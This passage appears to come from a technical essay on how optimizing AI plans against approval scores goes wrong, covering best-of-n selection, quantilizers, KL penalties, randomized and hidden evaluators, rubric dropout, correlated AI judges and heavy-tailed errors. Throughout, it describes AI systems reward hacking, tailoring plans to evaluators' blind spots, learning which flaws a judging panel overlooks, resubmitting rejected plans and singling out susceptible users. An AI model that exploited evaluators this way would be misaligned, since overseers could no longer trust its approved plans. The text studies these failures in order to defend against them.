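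Researchers often measure this kind of pressure by the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank by score, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The winner of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

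With natural logarithms, this gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 for $n = 100$, and 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.21 for $n = 10{,}000$.

Many papers presented the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, however many candidates the model draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the $n$ candidates, which is normally true of long written plans.

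Divergence is a poor measure of danger, though. As $n$ increases from 100 to 10,000, divergence slightly more than doubles, but the chance of a flawed winner in the 1-in-1,000 model rises from 6.5% to 83%. To choose $n$ well, developers need to know how true value changes as $n$ grows.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a way to find the best setting. They state a theorem that as $n$ increases in best-of-n, average true value either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. They apply it to any bounded measure of true value, which is too general, because the average could reverse several times if true value rose and fell repeatedly as the score increased. But if true value rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as in the 1-in-1,000 model, the average has at most one peak, which in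 that model is at about $n = 50$.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of outputs that have both an ordinary score and a score from a gold judge, a stronger evaluator kept out of training. It can also tune soft best-of-n, in which the system picks candidate $i$ with a probability that rises with its score $r_i$:

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

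At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The best $\lambda$ is the point where, among the outputs the system selects, those with higher ranking scores no longer tend to have higher true value.

Khalaf and colleagues tried this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with scores they had altered to reverse the order of the best responses. Even when the scores were wrong only for the top 5%, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, tuning again avoided the decline. When a reward model disagreed with the gold judge throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

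In robot experiments, researchers can control the checker's mistakes. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* uses a robot-control model that proposes short sequences of movements and a checker that simulates each one to score its progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the checker's simulation, such as making the arm respond too strongly to commands. Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidate sequences from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the checker was perfect.

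Even when the robot could choose only among actions that the checker rated safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Soft selection helped more than this filtering. With 75 candidates and an arm that responded too strongly in simulation, it raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains were smaller when the checker's estimates of object positions were wrong, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

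Another option is to change how the system uses the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-n that doesn't require retraining the reward model.

### Penalizing distance from the starting model

Training on ratings usually includes a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for KL divergence from the original model. Beirami and colleagues give the distribution that best balances the score against this penalty:

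$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

In the 1-in-1,000 model, the formula raises the average score of sound plans from 0 to $1/\beta$ and multiplies the odds of a flawed plan by $e^{3/\beta}$. The share of flawed plans is about 2% with $\beta = 1$, 29% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 89% with $\beta = 1/3$.

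The KL penalty protects less well than a quantilizer against a rare, attractive flaw. If developers set $\beta$ to give the same average approval as a draw from the top 10%, about 9% of the plans are flawed, compared with 1% for the quantilizer. The penalty limits only how far the distribution moves on average, while the quantilizer limits how much likelier any single plan can become. A draw from the top 10% has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.3, and another distribution with the same divergence could put 43% of its probability on flawed plans. The penalty can do even worse when very large scoring errors are common.

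### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before true value starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues worked out when to stop training on small decision problems, such as crossing a grid.

An agent's behavior can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. All possible behaviors together form a solid with flat faces. Any reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and behavior earns more reward the farther it lies in that direction. Training on a proxy reward therefore moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the point hits a face of the solid. The point must then move along that face, which may raise the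 proxy while lowering the true reward. Each new face changes the direction again and brings another risk that the true reward will fall.

Suppose developers know that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, and training is now moving at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy. True reward is certain to keep rising only if $\phi + \theta$ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently $\cos\phi > \sin\theta$. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is proportional to $\cos\phi$, so developers can watch this rate and stop training when it falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. If the proxy could be off by up to 30 degrees, they should stop when the rate drops below half its maximum.

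In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline in true reward. It also often stopped too soon, because it guards against every reward function within the angle, though only one of them is the true reward. On average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. Declines had occurred in only 19.3% of the runs, so most runs didn't need the protection. The rule also requires a correct limit on $\theta$. If the proxy is worse than people think, stopping early might not help at all.

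### Is the performance cost too high?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects quantilizers and satisficers as a main safeguard. It argues that they restrict all of an agent's planning, which would probably reduce performance too much for the safety gained.

Limiting the search loses value when the scores are accurate. If the 1-in-1,000 model had no flawed plans, the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans would have an average true value of 3.85, compared with 2.67 for a plan drawn at random from the top 1%. But an operator can limit selection by approval without limiting the rest of the AI's work. For example, an AI can calculate the load on a foundation as carefully as possible and still choose at random among the plans that score well. Operators could also limit the search only for plans that are hard to reverse, and let the AI search freely where mistakes do little harm and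 are soon noticed.

A quantilizer may also miss the best plans, because its limit on how much likelier a plan can become applies to good plans as well as bad ones. If a brilliant solution has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the source, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ will choose it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This hardly matters for a routine cellar, but it may rule out any useful answer to a problem that people have never solved.

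### Risk over many decisions

Even a strictly limited search somewhat favors flawed plans, and the risk of carrying one out grows with the number of decisions. In the 1-in-1,000 model, an operator who draws from the top 10% for each of 100 separate decisions has a 62% chance of carrying out at least one flawed plan, compared with 9.5% when drawing directly from the source.

The bound weakens much faster when the decisions are parts of one plan. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can make any single step ten times more likely. Over six steps chosen this way, it can make a particular combination a million times more likely, so six ordinary-looking steps may add up to a plan that no person would propose. To keep the overall factor at ten, the AI would have to choose each step from the top 68%, which leaves very little selection. MIRI reports that Taylor had already found that quantilizers do poorly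 in repeated games.

Applying the quantilizer once, to complete plans, avoids this multiplication. But doing so conflicts with MONA, a training method from Farquhar and colleagues that works best when each step is small enough for an overseer to judge.

### Whether the source deserves trust

A quantilizer can multiply the risk already present in its source. If one in 100 of the source's plans would cause a disaster, those plans could make up the entire top 1%, so a draw from that group has no safety guarantee. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions could come from, and no answer is fully satisfactory. People's own plans are one candidate, but people planned the transport projects Flyvbjerg studied, which ran far over budget. A language model that imitates people is another, but if developers have already trained it on ratings, that training has partly selected for approval before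 the quantilizer runs.

Building a quantilizer from a modern AI system is also harder than defining one. A contributor to the research group Forethought wrote in a comment on its newsletter that how to train one is an open problem. Sampling many plans and picking one of the best at random is easy, but it doesn't control any optimization the model does while writing each plan.

### Ways around the limit

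An AI might satisfy the definition of mildness without being mild, for example by handing the task to an unrestricted optimizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such plans are rare in the source it samples from. This answer was more reassuring in 2015, because people now routinely hand work to AI agents, and a source that imitates people will include plans to do the same.

People can also undo the limit by rejecting plans until one looks excellent or by inviting many suppliers to bid. Suppose 100 firms each use a quantilizer to submit one plan from the top 1%, and the client picks the most convincing one. In the 1-in-1,000 model, the client gets a flawed plan about 83% of the time, the same as if one firm had submitted the best of 10,000.

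Competition makes matters worse if some firms search harder than others. Suppose one firm offers a plan from the top 1%, with an average approval score of 2.75, and another offers the best of 10,000 plans, with an average of 4.57. A client who can't see the flaws will usually prefer the second firm, which puts pressure on the first to give up its limit. Clients could counter this by judging firms on results, but that works only if the flaws show up before the contracts are signed.

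### A limit for all general-purpose AI

If firms that hold back lose business, one remedy is a limit that applies to everyone. Maier, Maier and David argued in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025) that general-purpose AI needs such a limit. They start from two kinds of error. Training never achieves its stated objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are finite. The objective also never matches what the developers want, because nobody can write down human preferences completely.

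Maier and colleagues argue that developers of a general-purpose system can't measure how common very large errors are, because they have no formula for true value. Without that measurement, they argue, developers can't know in advance where further optimization will begin to do harm. They expect a system optimized past this point to resist correction, which might make the damage irreversible. They conclude that developers should stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models enough to prevent further optimization.

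HedgeTune can find the point where searching harder starts to lower the scores given by a gold judge, the evaluator whose scores are treated as true quality. It therefore seems to be an exception to the claim that nobody can tell when more search will make results worse, but it depends on the gold judge being right. Such a judge may be good enough for summaries and chat replies, but it may miss the same flaws as everyone else in a plan whose results take twenty years to appear.

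Developers can't determine from the argument how large the margin should be. If they can't locate the breaking point, they can't tell whether a proposed limit is safely below it or whether existing systems have already passed it. A quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on the breaking point, but it applies only to tasks for which people already have a source of plans they trust.

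## Randomizing, hiding and multiplying evaluators

Operators can also make the evaluation harder to exploit without limiting the AI's search for plans. A builder who knows that a particular surveyor never checks drainage can leave out the drainage layer without being caught, but has more reason to do the work properly if he doesn't know which surveyor will come. Similarly, an AI cannot tailor a plan to one evaluator's blind spot if it doesn't know who will judge the plan or by what criteria.

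### Four ways to make a measure harder to game

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends secrecy, randomization, diversification and post hoc specification to people who design performance measures for schools, companies and governments.

Secrecy works best when people understand the goal but not the measure. Pupils know what subject an exam covers but not the questions, so they have to learn the subject. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people collect rewards and work out what earned them. He suggests using a secret measure once and then replacing it, as schools do when they write new exams each year. An AI in training receives many thousands of scores, so it has far more chances than a pupil to learn hidden criteria.

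With randomization, people may know all the criteria, but each one's weight is set at random. Gaming any single criterion then brings less benefit on average. But random weights match the designer's real priorities less closely than weights chosen deliberately.

Post hoc specification means choosing the criteria after the work is done. A homeowner could collect all the bids before deciding whether to show them to a drainage expert or a structural engineer. This also lets evaluators mark down tricks they hadn't foreseen. But they may pick criteria that justify the bid they already liked. Manheim suggests allowing them only to drop or reweight items on a list agreed in advance, or leaving the choice to an uninvolved third party.

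Diversification adds measures to cover what the existing ones leave out. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't count, and adding even a crude measure of them reduces the pressure to cut those classes. But extra measures don't help if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop them from cheating.

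### Ten evaluators

Suppose an operator has ten evaluators, each with a different blind spot, who reject any plan with a flaw they notice. One of them never checks drainage. If an AI knows that she will judge its plan, it can submit one whose only flaw is in the drainage, and the plan will pass. If the operator secretly picks one of the ten at random, the same plan has a 10% chance of passing. If all ten instead overlooked drainage, the plan would pass whoever was picked.

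The 10% figure applies to a single attempt. If the AI can resubmit the plan after each rejection and the operator draws a new evaluator each time, the plan has a 52% chance of passing within seven attempts and a 90% chance within 22. The operator can prevent this by making rejections final, or by sending every plan to two different evaluators, since no single flaw would get past both. The draw also has to stay secret. An evaluator's questions may reveal who she is, and some models trained on user feedback have learned to single out susceptible users.

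Even a perfectly secret draw gives the AI something to aim at. Let $A_j(p)$ be the score that evaluator $j$ would give plan $p$. With $J$ evaluators, each equally likely to judge, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_j(p)] = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} A_j(p)$$

The right-hand side is the average score of the whole pool. An AI that maximizes its expected score under a secret draw therefore chooses the same plan as it would if all ten evaluators judged openly and the operator averaged their scores. To do this, the AI needs to know how the pool scores plans on average, but not which evaluator will be drawn.

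To see where this leads the search, split each evaluator's error into a part $C(p)$ that all of them share and a part $U_j(p)$ peculiar to evaluator $j$. The score is then the plan's true value plus both:

$$A_j(p) = V(p) + C(p) + U_j(p)$$

When the pool of evaluators is large and varied, their individual errors mostly cancel out. The AI can then raise its average score only by improving the plan or by finding one that the evaluators collectively overrate. Optimization therefore shifts toward their shared blind spots.

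### Incentives that depend on chance

Using uncertainty to discourage gaming is an old idea. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would have to study a whole field if they didn't know which part the examination would cover. But this works only on candidates who dislike risk.

Suppose a student has ten hours to revise two topics, and a coin toss will decide which one the exam covers. Each hour on topic A earns 1.1 marks if A comes up, and each hour on topic B earns 1 mark if B comes up. A student who wants the highest average mark spends all ten hours on A, for an average of 5.5 marks, compared with 5.25 for an even split. A student who dreads a zero will study both. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the mark, for example, the best split is about 5.2 hours on A and 4.8 on B.

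Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work this out for an employer who wants balanced effort on two tasks. Only the worker knows which task he finds easier. If pay is a known weighted sum of the results on the two tasks, the employer cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which task counts for more. As long as the worker still does some of each task, the gap between his efforts is

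$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

where $r$ is his aversion to risk, $\beta$ the strength of the incentive, $k$ the relative weight of the task that counts for less, and $\lambda$ how much more costly he finds the harder task. The more he dislikes risk, the smaller the gap. A worker who is indifferent to risk ignores the harder task completely, just as he would if both tasks had equal weights that he knew in advance.

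Randomizing also costs the employer more, because a worker who dislikes risk wants higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer cares too little about balance.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, so it treats a randomly chosen evaluator much like the average of all the possible evaluators. Developers can make it risk-averse by changing how they turn scores into rewards. For example, they could average the square roots of the evaluators' scores or reward each plan according to its lowest score.

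### Average score, lowest score and unanimity

Suppose the ten evaluators agree about everything except one hidden flaw. The flaw saves money, so each evaluator who misses it scores the plan three points higher. Each evaluator who notices it takes off three points and rejects the plan.

| Evaluators who miss the flaw | Chance of passing one secret draw | Effect on the average score | Effect on the lowest score |
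|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2.4 | −3 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.6 | −3 |
| 6 | 60% | +0.6 | −3 |
| 9 | 90% | +2.4 | −3 |
| 10 | 100% | +3 | +3 |

An AI that maximizes the average score gains from the flaw once more than half of the evaluators miss it. If evaluators who noticed the flaw deducted only one point, it would be enough for three to miss it. An AI that maximizes the lowest score gains from the flaw only if all ten miss it. Requiring unanimous approval has the same effect when evaluators simply pass or fail a plan.

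Strict rules also block good plans. If each evaluator independently rejects 5% of sound plans, a panel of ten will unanimously approve only 60% of them. The panel will reject unusual plans most often, because at least one evaluator is likely to misunderstand them.

Requiring unanimous approval protects an operator less when more flaws fool the whole panel. If one in ten hidden flaws would fool every evaluator, unanimity helps about as much as AI helpers that expose 90% of flawed plans. As with the helpers, a harder search eventually finds plans with flaws that go undetected.

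In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared several ways of combining five AI judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, and the answer with the best combined score was kept. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems. Ranking answers by their average score selected a correct one for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% when ranking by the lowest score any judge gave and 7.5% when using the best single judge. These differences are too small to show that any rule was better than averaging. Across all the possible panels, five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than one and overrated the chosen answers less.

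### Removing criteria at random

An operator can randomize the criteria instead of the evaluators. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* while training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a rubric averaging nearly 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the judge considered met. At each training step, the researchers removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and all 16 were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards were comparable.

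Every 20 steps, the researchers gave the model questions from separate tests. Both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers against the full checklists. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much to run.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. The table compares this model with and without 50% dropout. Except for the peaks, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

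| | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Highest gold score during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Criteria the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Reward in training (full checklist) | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

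Dropout raised the gold score by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on science questions. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, about a quarter less than the 21.5-point fall without it. Dropout's advantage persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. When they removed 60% of the criteria, however, the medical score ended up 0.5 points lower than with no dropout.

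The medical gain may be partly luck, because the researchers ran most settings only once. With the 4-billion-parameter model, one run with 50% dropout scored 26.2% on medical questions, 3.0 points above the run without dropout. A second run at the same rate scored 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. The seven-point gain is less likely to be due to chance, though it also comes from a single run.

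### Why random criteria work through noise

The training algorithm reinforces an answer according to how far it beats the other answers to the same question. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ the amount by which answer $i$ beats the group average on that criterion. With the full checklist, the answer's lead is $u_i = \sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion has an independent chance $f$ of removal, the lead $\tilde u_i$ on the shortened checklist satisfies

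$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead by the same factor, which makes no difference because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group. Dropout therefore favors the same answers on average as the full checklist does, just as a random draw of evaluators favors the same plans as their average score.

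Dropout makes an answer's lead noisier when the lead comes from one criterion than when it is spread over several. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. With 50% dropout, both lead by two points on average, but the first answer's lead is either four points or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second answer's lead has a standard deviation of 1. Noisy reinforcement slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of one-criterion tricks more than the learning of broad improvements.

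Yang and colleagues treat this account as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism. The equations also leave out a later step, in which the algorithm divides the lead by the spread of scores in the group. That spread also depends on which criteria remain. But the account fits the method's partial success. If the average reward still favors a trick, noise can delay the model in learning it without removing the incentive.

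Overlapping criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same feature and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise the feature is still rewarded. The researchers therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so that the reward for the feature disappears about half the time. With the largest model, this raised the gold score by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science. Evaluators with the same blind spot present the same problem, because removing one leaves others that will still approve the flaw.

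Developers can look for a checklist's faults before training, which Manheim calls pre-gaming, instead of varying the faulty checklist. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an AI write bad answers that satisfy every criterion. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A separate AI judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the checklist to catch it. In tests, the repaired checklists identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. This approach can repair only flaws that the confirming judge recognizes, so a flaw that all the models miss would remain.

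### How far AI judges make the same mistakes

A panel of AI judges protects against a flaw only if some of the judges notice it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, correcting for the overlap expected by chance given their accuracy. They found that the more capable of the 130 models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more overlap among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

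Overlap reduces the number of independent opinions in a panel. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average score is only as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges join the panel, this number stays below $1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is positive.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine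 judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. Changing the model family, the instruction style or the random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

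Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the AI panels. But the answer most people gave counted as correct, even if most people were mistaken. The comparison therefore can't reveal the shared human blind spots that an AI seeking human approval would exploit.

These correlations limit how much a panel of judges can reduce overrating when an AI searches through many plans. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 equally good plans, and each judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that a single judge rates highest is overrated by 3.2 points on average. Averaging the ratings of nine independent judges would reduce this to 1.1 points. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, nine judges reduce it only to 2.2, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 2.0.

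We cannot tell from the judges' disagreements how large their shared error is. If ten judges all give a plan 8 points, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 2 and all ten overrated it by 6. Only evidence from outside the panel can show which is right. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that one can add any amount to a plan's true value and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score.

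### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train a model against several reward models at once. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), in the favorable case where the errors of $n$ reward models average out to zero, the shortfall in true reward from training against all of them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many reward models halves it. Adding reward models does not reduce the errors that they all share.

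Real ensembles contain both kinds of error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, both in training and in choosing among finished outputs. Ensembles whose members had different random seeds from the start of pretraining, the initial training on text, did better than those whose members differed only in the later training on human preferences. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because every member gave high scores to some of the same faulty outputs.

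*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes a model trained to solve math problems using the judgments of several AI evaluators. The model's reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

### When a held-out evaluator stops being held out

A held-out evaluator is one whose judgments have not influenced the plan. Using a different model from the one that guided the search is not always enough. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The largest Qwen2.5 model tested as a judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in the same family and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate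 on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

An independent evaluator no longer serves as a held-out check once the operator repeatedly uses its verdicts to select plans. If each seriously flawed plan has an independent 2% chance of passing, an AI that submits 100 different ones has an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

Choices that don't look like approving plans can also select for a judge's errors. If developers use a gold judge to choose among five dropout rates, they slightly favor whichever rate benefits from that judge's errors. Choosing among five options applies little selection pressure, and averaging over many test questions removes most of the random error. An automated process that tried thousands of settings and kept the one with the highest gold score would apply much more pressure, and averaging would not remove the judge's consistent biases.

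The danger grows if the AI learns from each verdict. Afrin and Shihab prove that when the spread of a panel's average error has a known limit $v$, choosing the best of $K$ candidates overstates quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant bias. The bound also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the limit still holds given everything the search has learned. An AI that has discovered which flaws the panel overlooks can propose plans with those flaws, and the bound then no longer applies.

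Operators can preserve a held-out evaluator by using it only for a final decision and replacing it before the next decision, as Manheim recommends for secret measures. They still have to decide whose judgment to trust. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the judges tended to prefer opposite answers.

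## When more optimization lowers true quality

When a harder search makes plans look better than they are, the plans themselves may be better or worse than those from a weaker search. If they are better, the operator can discount their inflated scores and keep searching. If they are worse, discounting isn't enough, and the operator needs a limit on the search, better evaluators or a different kind of AI. The outcome depends on how the evaluators' errors are distributed and on whether the largest errors fall on bad plans.

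### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose a plan's approval score is its true value plus an error, $A = V + E$. The two are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero. If $m$ is the average true value of all plans, then plans with a score of $s$ have an average true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid A = s] = m + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,(s-m)$$

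Smith and Winkler use this formula to correct an estimate. The fraction is always positive, so true value rises in a straight line with the score, and more searching always helps.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula and show that it nearly holds for small, bounded errors of any shape. They also point out that if true quality falls while the score rises in an experiment, independent normal errors cannot be the explanation.

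### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(E > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

When value and error are both normally distributed, a plan with a very high score probably has a fairly high value and a fairly large error. When only the errors are heavy-tailed, as financial returns often are, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of the plan's value.

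*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that as the approval threshold for plans rises, the average true value of the plans above it can eventually fall back to the average of all plans. The theorem assumes that errors in approval are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail.

The table compares the two cases for plans whose true values follow N(0,1). Both kinds of error have a variance of 3. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails.

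| Approval score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

At modest scores, the heavy-tailed evaluator is more reliable, because most of its errors are small. True value peaks at a score slightly above 3 and then declines toward zero. An operator who searches past that point gets a worse plan than a moderate search would find, though still no worse on average than a plan picked at random. The search does worse than a random pick only if large errors fall mainly on bad plans.

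### Why a KL penalty can fail

With heavy-tailed scores, a model can raise its average score enormously while hardly changing its behavior, so a penalty on KL divergence may do little to restrain it. If an output's frequency rises from $q$ to a much larger but still small $p$, and the model otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is about

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} - p$$

Suppose one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that instead produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, at a divergence of 0.15. If the chance of exceeding a score is inversely proportional to the cube of that score, one output in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. Producing those once in 100,000 attempts gives the same 10-point gain at a divergence of 0.0003. If scores followed N(0,1), a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

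Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever scores are heavy-tailed, some model can reach any average score, however high, while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model. Its true value hardly changes, because nearly all its outputs are the same as before. They prove only that such models exist, and training may well settle on a different one. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the divergence penalty raises true value, without limit if true value is unbounded.

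Scores from the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not look heavy-tailed. One model, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages from a chat model. When the researchers used an optimization method to search for text with extreme scores, the highest-scoring text they found was extremely improbable and scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing that text 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 but require a divergence of 13, which is more than choosing the best of a million candidates requires. They could search only a tiny part of the space, so they may have missed more extreme cases.

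### Which case approval resembles

Human ratings usually have a ceiling. On a scale from 1 to 10, no rating can be more than nine points too high, so the theorem about unlimited scores doesn't apply. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. A ceiling can also weaken the search, because an AI can't use the ratings to choose among plans that all have the highest rating.

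In the model where one plan in 1,000 has an attractive hidden flaw, suppose evaluators cap scores at 3 and the AI breaks ties at random. The chance that the winning plan is flawed then never exceeds 27%, however many plans the AI compares. Without the cap, that chance approaches 100% as the number of plans grows. With it, the search becomes roughly a random draw from the top 0.2% of plans. Flawed winners still do enough harm to bring the average true value down to about −0.3.

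This protection disappears if the AI can rank the tied plans in some other way. A model that predicts ratings can usually distinguish a plan that 90% of people would rate 10 from one that 99% would. A ceiling on ratings also doesn't limit harm, since a plan that everyone rates 10 may still be disastrous.

Blind spots create a different problem from heavy tails. An evaluator either notices that the drainage layer is missing or doesn't, and an evaluator who misses it overrates plans that would leave the cellar wet. In the 1-in-1,000 model, every score comes from a normal, light-tailed distribution, but the average true value of the selected plans still falls far below that of a random plan because the largest errors all belong to flawed plans.

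Kwa and colleagues give an example in which such a dependence arises even though evaluators are right on average about plans of every quality. True values follow N(0,1), and evaluators judge very good and very bad plans perfectly. On middling plans, worth between −1 and 1, their errors have a standard deviation of 2. A plan that scores 10 is then almost certainly a middling plan that was heavily overrated, because a true value of 10 would be far rarer. In the limit, the average true value of the highest scorers is 1 (not 0, as the researchers state), because the best middling plans need the smallest errors to reach a high score. More searching cannot raise this average further.

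Approval of plans probably combines ordinary noise with a few blind spots. The noise makes the chosen plans fall short of their approval scores, but it doesn't make a harder search harmful. Whether a harder search eventually does harm depends on how many of the highest-scoring plans exploit the blind spots and how much damage those plans do.

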